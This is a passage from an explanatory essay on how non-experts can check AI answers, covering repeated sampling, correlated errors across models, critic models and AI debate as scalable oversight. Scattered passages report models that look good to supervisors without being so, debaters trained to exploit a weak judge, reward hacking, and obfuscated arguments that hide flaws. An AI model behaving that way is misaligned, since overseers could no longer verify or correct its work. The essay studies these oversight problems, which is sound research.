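where Σ means adding up over the groups and log is the natural logarithm. For ten answers, it comes out as follows:

| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
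| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| All different | 2.30 |

The number measures how scattered the answers are, not how likely the most common one is to be right, so an even split between two answers scores lower than a split with a clear favourite. Ten identical answers score 0 even if all ten are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a simple check of this kind. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined to answer. The entropy of two answers is either 0 or 0.69, so this is the same as accepting an answer only when the entropy is 0. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores in the paper.

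| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 55% → 63% |

Asking twice gives a large improvement and requires no knowledge of the subject. About a third of the wrong answers from the first three models still passed the check. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was about two-thirds, possibly because the model had already declined the questions on which its answers would have varied.

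Asking a model the same question repeatedly won't expose a mistake it makes every time. It may make such a mistake when its training text contains a popular misconception.

Repeated sampling suits questions with short answers. Ten op-eds on rent control will differ in wording and argument even if all of them are sound. But a reader can turn a single claim from a draft into a question and ask it several times. For example, she can ask how far the number of homes to let in Harwick has fallen since 2019. The question should leave out the draft's figure, because the model may repeat it. For code, she can ask for several programs, run them on the same input and group them by their output.

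### Asking several models

A second model may not make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right about 90% of the time.

Goldman shows why independence matters so much. A second opinion that agrees with the first multiplies the odds that the first is right by

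chance that the second source agrees if the first is right / chance that it agrees if the first is wrong.

For a second independent model that is right 80% of the time, this ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the odds were 4 to 1 after the first model's answer, the second model's agreement raises them to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower agrees with the guru whether he is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1, and a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. The ratio is also 1 for someone who agrees with the guru only half the time, if their agreement doesn't depend on whether he is right.

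Language models share more mistakes than independent experts would, but fewer than if they simply copied one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For another set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

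Some of this overlap is probably harmless. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, for people too. If the answer key is wrong, good models will also agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. In the set of 71, a shared developer added only about two percentage points to the overlap. So getting a second opinion from a different company's model helps less than one might hope. Models have also become more accurate since 2025, so their errors may now overlap more.

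Suppose we take a majority vote of the three models' answers, and that some questions fool all three while their other mistakes are independent. Each model is still right 80% of the time overall.

| Share of questions that fool all three | Majority is right | Answer is right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| 10% | 87% | 86% |
| 15% | 84% | 83% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |

If all three models give the same wrong answer to one question in ten, the majority answer is still fairly reliable, but unanimity becomes a much weaker sign that an answer is right. A user could rightly trust three matching answers from independent models, but here about one in seven unanimous answers is wrong.

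Language models sometimes agree almost unanimously on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 picked the same wrong option. Those models are old, and seven questions out of 12,000 is very few, but a user would have had no sign of the mistake from the answers.

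A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best model in it, because several weak models can outvote a strong one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). When models differ that much, a user might do better to ask only the best one. Averaging can also give poor results. In Douven's study, the plain average of 15 models' probabilities scored 0.313 on the 94 statements that were settled as true or false after all the models' training had ended, again a worse score than always saying 0.5 would get.

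Douven got 0.241 by weighting the models with a formula he had fitted to earlier statements. The formula favored models whose errors differed from the others' over models that were accurate on their own. Nine of the 15 models got a negative weight, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined estimate. A user can't find such weights without questions whose answers she already knows, and 0.241 is barely better than 0.25. Panels of model judges also cancel only the errors their members don't share.

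Checking an answer against other models is more useful for finding possible errors than for confirming that the answer is right. If two models give different dates for the same event, at least one is wrong, and the reader knows what to look up. If they agree, their agreement is stronger evidence when they reached the answer independently. Goldman's examples of independence are two eyewitnesses who saw the event separately and two scientists who ran separate experiments. The slow program for the largest-sum problem provides this kind of check because it uses a different method. For a factual claim, a reader could have one model answer from memory and another find the official record, which is better than asking five models to answer from memory.

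### What past success shows

Goldman argues that people without expertise can sometimes tell whether an expert's past answers were right, because many claims that only experts can judge at first can later be checked by anyone. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day everyone there will be able to see for themselves. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something, even if nobody else understands how she makes them. A driver who knows nothing about engines can likewise check a repair by seeing whether the car starts.

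People can often judge a program by its results. After a few months, a shopkeeper knows whether a model's scripts have added up her takings correctly, if she has compared the totals with her bank statements. An op-ed's claim that repealing a rent cap will bring landlords back is a prediction that readers can test only if the city repeals the cap, and even then people will argue about what caused the change.

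A model's past success is a reason to trust its new answer if the new question resembles the old ones and, ideally, comes from the same pool. If a model correctly answered 30 questions drawn at random from a company's customer emails, its error rate on such emails is likely to be below 10%, so its answer to the next one is probably correct too. But three kinds of change can make the record misleading.

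**The form of the question changes.** On the Colombian benchmark, the best model answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to write their answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the laws they cited were the right ones. The two scores use different scales, so the drop isn't exactly from 90% to 45%, and Manrique and colleagues gave the models no web access, which would probably have helped. Still, anyone who relied on the multiple-choice scores would have trusted the written answers far too much. Those scores would have been a good guide to which model to choose, though, because the models ranked in nearly the same order on both tests (a rank correlation of 0.94).

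A model's record on general questions may not hold for specialist ones. Sadi and colleagues found that models got 34.0% of general questions wrong and 57.4% of specialist ones. Doing well on harder questions doesn't guarantee doing well on easier ones either. Manrique and colleagues found that models did best on legal questions of medium complexity, whereas people who can answer those can nearly always answer easy ones. The easy questions included whether a particular law exists, which a model has to remember and can't reason out.

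**The answers are no longer in the training data.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 69.9% of Douven's statements that had come true or false before its training ended, and on 44.2% of the later ones. Its training data probably included the outcomes of many of the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of the 15 models on the first 208 statements but ninth on the 94 that could not have been in any model's training data. A user who tests a model on famous past events, or on questions from a published exam, may be testing its memory.

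The best test questions are private ones that resemble the work a user wants done. Someone with ten years of letters from her solicitor can give a model the questions she asked him and compare its answers with his. She would have to repeat the test after each update, since the new version may fail on questions the old one answered well.

### Does it take an expert to choose an expert?

John Wentworth's essay *What Money Cannot Buy* argues that a rich person can't simply buy the expertise she lacks. Her money will attract plenty of real experts and plenty of people who only look like experts, and if she can't tell them apart, she won't know whom to pay.

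The same objection applies to Goldman's criteria, because it takes some expertise to know which credentials are hard to get, whether two experts reached their views independently, or whether past cases resemble the present one. The solicitor's client might not notice that her new question falls under a different area of law from her old ones.

Goldman could reply that some results are visible to everyone and too unlikely to be luck. Doctors choose from thousands of medicines, so a doctor whose patients keep recovering faster than untreated people isn't just guessing. A layperson who has found one real expert this way can ask that expert about others. To judge a model, she could pay the expert once to grade 50 of its answers.

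Models are also easier to test than human experts. Few surgeons would agree to answer 300 test questions for every new patient, but putting that many to a model costs very little. The client doesn't need to know the law to run her test, because the solicitor has already supplied the answers.

These replies work well for programs and short factual questions. They help much less with the claim that the cap drove landlords out of Harwick, because nobody can observe Harwick over the same years without the cap. A model could have a perfect record on dates and quotations and still be poor at this kind of inference. To judge the claim, the reader needs to learn some economics or find an economist she has good reason to trust.

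## Can critiques and debates by models stand in for an expert?

A reader who has no economist to ask can have a model look for flaws in the claim that the cap drove landlords out of Harwick. She can also have two models argue opposite sides and decide which made the better case. Researchers have tested both methods, mostly because they expect AI systems to become more capable than the people who supervise them. They call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight, and a non-expert judging a model's answer already faces a small version of it.

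### How to test a substitute for an expert

A fair test needs non-experts, who don't know the right answers, and experts, who do. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a test in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers call it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts use the model to do a task they couldn't do alone, without consulting experts. Experts who took no part then check the results. For example, people with no medical training could try to get sound medical advice out of a model, and doctors would judge how well they did. If the non-experts do about as well as experts would have, their method can replace an expert on that task.

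A commenter on Cotra's post thought the most likely failure was a model that looks good to its human supervisors but isn't. The experts can catch this during the test, but they won't be there when people use the method afterwards.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version that used an answer key instead of experts. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with an Anthropic model. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, too long to read in the five minutes participants had.

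| Share of answers that were right | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompt | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model's help closed a little more than half the gap between people alone and experts. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a real user wouldn't, but their accuracy barely improved from the first half of the questions to the second. They also became somewhat overconfident. On the exam questions, 19% of the answers the group as a whole was most confident about were wrong.

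Free conversation with a model has proved hard to improve on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people who got more structured help did no better overall than people who simply consulted the model. In the second study, participants could also search the web freely. The model was already very accurate, so there was little room for improvement.

### Critics that point out flaws

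A critic model reads an answer and points out flaws, and a person decides whether they are real. The hope is that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary that places a story about a hard-working king in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the story is set in a video game. A reader who had missed the words "Minecraft Steve" at the end of the story could quickly confirm this by looking back at them.

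People who checked such summaries found about 50% more flaws when they had a model's critiques to help them. They also found the planted flaws in deliberately misleading summaries 50% more often. Larger models wrote answers whose flaws were harder to find, but they were also better at critiquing their own answers. However, the models seemed to detect some flaws that they left out of their critiques, so a critique that lists no flaws is only weak evidence that an answer is sound.

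OpenAI later trained a critic for code, CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that such critics caught more bugs than people paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones.

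Unlike those reviewers, a non-expert can't read the code, so she can't easily dismiss an invented bug. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a critic model flags 80% of faulty programs and 30% of working ones. If 90 out of 100 programs work, it flags 8 faulty programs and 27 working ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags are false alarms. Discarding every flagged program raises the share that work from 90% to 97%, but it also discards 27 working programs.

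A proper test of a model's critiques has to include sound answers as well as flawed ones, because a model that objected to everything would catch every flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides expert-annotated solutions of both kinds for such tests.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) deals with false alarms by requiring every critique to include a witness, which is evidence that a checker can evaluate within a fixed budget. A witness against a wrong answer might be a counterexample or a failing test. A critic can also show that the question is ambiguous by giving two conflicting readings of it. A critic who says the largest-sum program "mishandles negative numbers" would have to add a witness, such as "it returns 0 for the list −3, −1, −2." The reader can then run the program on that list, and she will see the correct answer if the critic invented the bug.

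The evidence against the op-ed's 12% figure might be a page of the city's own report. It is much harder to supply evidence for the objection that landlords left Harwick because interest rates rose.

### Why the truth might win a debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second model challenge the critic. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Both models are trained to win, so each is rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes.

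The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Someone defending a false conclusion has to defend every step, while the opponent needs to find only one bad step. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, too many for the judge to check. The debaters divide it into ten parts, and the opponent picks one that it says contains a mistake. They divide that part into ten again, and then once more, which leaves the judge a single step to check. If the opponent can always tell which part contains the mistake, the false argument loses.

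### Judges who couldn't see the text

Most experiments have used a simpler format, in which the judge reads a short exchange and picks a side. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science fiction stories they couldn't read. The debaters, many of them from a university debating team, had the story and could show the judge short verified quotes. In an arrangement called consultancy, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment in which all the debaters and advisers were language models.

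The judges picked the right answer out of two this often:

| Debaters and advisers | Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

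The second row shows no benefit from debate, probably because GPT-4 was poor as both a debater and an adviser. In debates, it kept reusing the same quotes. As an adviser, it argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges were right more often when it did so (87%) than when it argued for the right answer (74%). Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

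Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes. In about half of the mistakes with a single adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge never got the crucial evidence out of them. In a third of the mistakes in debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before the debaters could answer her latest reasoning. Someone staging a debate between two chatbots can avoid that by allowing another round whenever she changes her mind.

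*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary user is like a judge with a single adviser, because she questions one model about the answer it gave. But the percentages for single advisers don't apply to her, because a chatbot doesn't normally defend a wrong answer half the time.

### When the judge lacks skill

The judges in those experiments didn't have the story, but could have answered most of the questions by reading it. A person who can't program may read every line of a program and still not know whether it works, so a debate has to make up for missing skill as well as missing information.

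In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps language models judge answers, using nine sets of questions. When the judges couldn't see the text the questions were about, debate usually helped, but letting them read the text helped more. On questions about maths, logic, coding and general knowledge, where the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate still beat a single adviser. But the judges most relevant to the problem did only slightly better with debate than with no help, or no better.

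Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser argue for the answer it believed, which is closer to what a chatbot does. The adviser convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In the formula for an imperfect check, this makes a about equal to b, so a judge's approval was almost no evidence that the answer was right. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges accepted slightly fewer of its right answers but rejected many more of its wrong ones.

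In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people without withholding a text from them. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consulting a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

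The improvement is statistically significant, but with only about 90 people in that group, chance could explain why they did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy further, to 65.3%. The researchers wrote the statements and no outside expert checked them, so some of the answers marked as correct may be wrong.

Model judges benefited less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. These models probably knew many of the facts beforehand, so they had less to learn. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

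The same 2026 paper summarises a study of oversight in four games by Engels and colleagues (2025). Every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger, though debate succeeded more often than the other methods for a given gap in ability.

### Contested claims

Op-eds often cover subjects on which readers have already made up their minds. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after a session with GPT-4o, which had reference sources and cited them.

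Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over the adviser was 15 points for people with mainstream views and about 5 points for sceptics. The advantage for sceptics was not statistically significant, although debate raised their accuracy by 7 points.

The danger of a single adviser is clearest among people who were right at first. Only 49% of them kept the right answer after an adviser argued that they were wrong. Judges' confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.335 after they consulted an adviser, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. After a debate, the score was 0.231, slightly better than 0.25.

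Debate helped with a task close to checking an op-ed's facts, but after sessions of about 11 minutes, judges still got three in ten claims wrong, an error rate too high for a professional fact-checker.

### Does persuasive skill favour the wrong side?

Better models might make debates less reliable if skilled debaters can make false claims sound right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether models persuade better when they defend the truth. They did when people were already confident in the right answer. When people were unsure, true and false claims persuaded them about equally well. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of. Defending the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders.

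These conversations involved a single model, with no opponent to dispute its claims. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments for each turn and choosing the most convincing one. This made model judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, because advisers arguing for the wrong answer gained the most. In debates, the side arguing for the right answer gained more, so judges became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect on a wider range of questions.

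The benefit depended on evidence the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. All the models had also received training that encourages honesty, and models trained only to win might argue differently. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training debaters against a weaker model judge improved accuracy on maths but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They also cite a later study by Kenton and colleagues, which found that training with debate reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) compared with a standard method.

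### A flaw that neither side can find

The argument that the truth should win assumes that the honest debater can find the mistake. Suppose a model claims that repealing the cap will bring landlords back to Harwick, and supports this with a simulation that rests on 200 assumptions. One of them is wrong and reverses the result. The opponent has good reason to doubt the conclusion but can't tell which assumption is wrong. If it picks one at random, it has a 1 in 200 chance of being right, so the judge will probably check a sound assumption and accept the simulation's result.

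If the judge instead accepted the complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere, she would also have to reject correct simulations, because an opponent can make the same complaint about them. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. The model that built the simulation may not be able to locate the mistake either, so asking it to be honest doesn't solve the problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover–estimator debate in 2025. One model breaks its claim into parts, and the other gives a probability that each part is true, so it can express doubt without naming the false part. They prove that an honest model can then win without doing much more computation than its opponent. The proof assumes that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An argument that depends on 200 independent steps all being true breaks that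 assumption. The conclusion is 82% likely if each step is 99.9% likely, but only 37% likely if each is 99.5% likely, and hardly anyone could tell those two probabilities apart for a single step.

Kenton and colleagues explain that the theory applies to debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts. Its guarantees therefore also don't cover two chat models that a user asks to disagree.

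Another approach is to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this with school maths problems. They trained a small model to check a larger model's solutions. The larger model was rewarded for solutions the checker accepted, which had to be correct in one role and wrong in the other. People with little time also became better at checking the solutions from the first role. However, the larger model solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. Someone who can't check the more accurate model's work may still be better off with the one whose solutions they can check.

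### Programs, op-eds and values

When one model defends a program and another identifies an input on which it fails, the user can run the program on that input instead of deciding which model argued better. The judges in Kenton and colleagues' coding questions could only read, so a user who runs the code may gain more from a debate than they did. But the program may still be wrong even if the second model finds no failing input. And if the models disagree about whether the code will be easy to maintain, the user still has to judge how convincing their arguments sound.

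The experiments with stories and COVID-19 claims are a fair guide to checking the facts in an op-ed. The reader should ask both models for exact quotes and check them herself, because a chatbot doesn't have the quote-verification tool used in the story experiments.

The claim that the cap drove landlords out is harder to check, since no document contains the answer. The two models will probably suggest more alternative causes than she would have thought of alone, but if neither can determine how much each cause mattered, she can't learn that from the debate.

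The op-ed also asserts that a city owes more to families looking for a home than to those who already have one. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on political and ethical questions, but it can still show her what she would be agreeing to. For example, the debate might bring up whether she would also put newcomers ahead of residents for school places. If she wouldn't, she may want to qualify the principle.

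A debate could also show that the principle makes no difference to the conclusion. If the cap has led landlords to stop doing repairs and left existing tenants worse off too, someone who cares most about those tenants might also want to repeal it. But if the conclusion depends on the principle, two judges could read the same debate and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, and an economist couldn't settle the matter for them.

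Michael and colleagues also warn that debaters could persuade the judge to frame the question in a way that leads her to an answer against her own interests. A debate about the same rent cap could open with "Should the city help families who are looking for a home?" or "Should landlords be free to raise the rent of people who already have one?", and the two questions suggest different answers. The reader is safer writing the question herself before the models start arguing.
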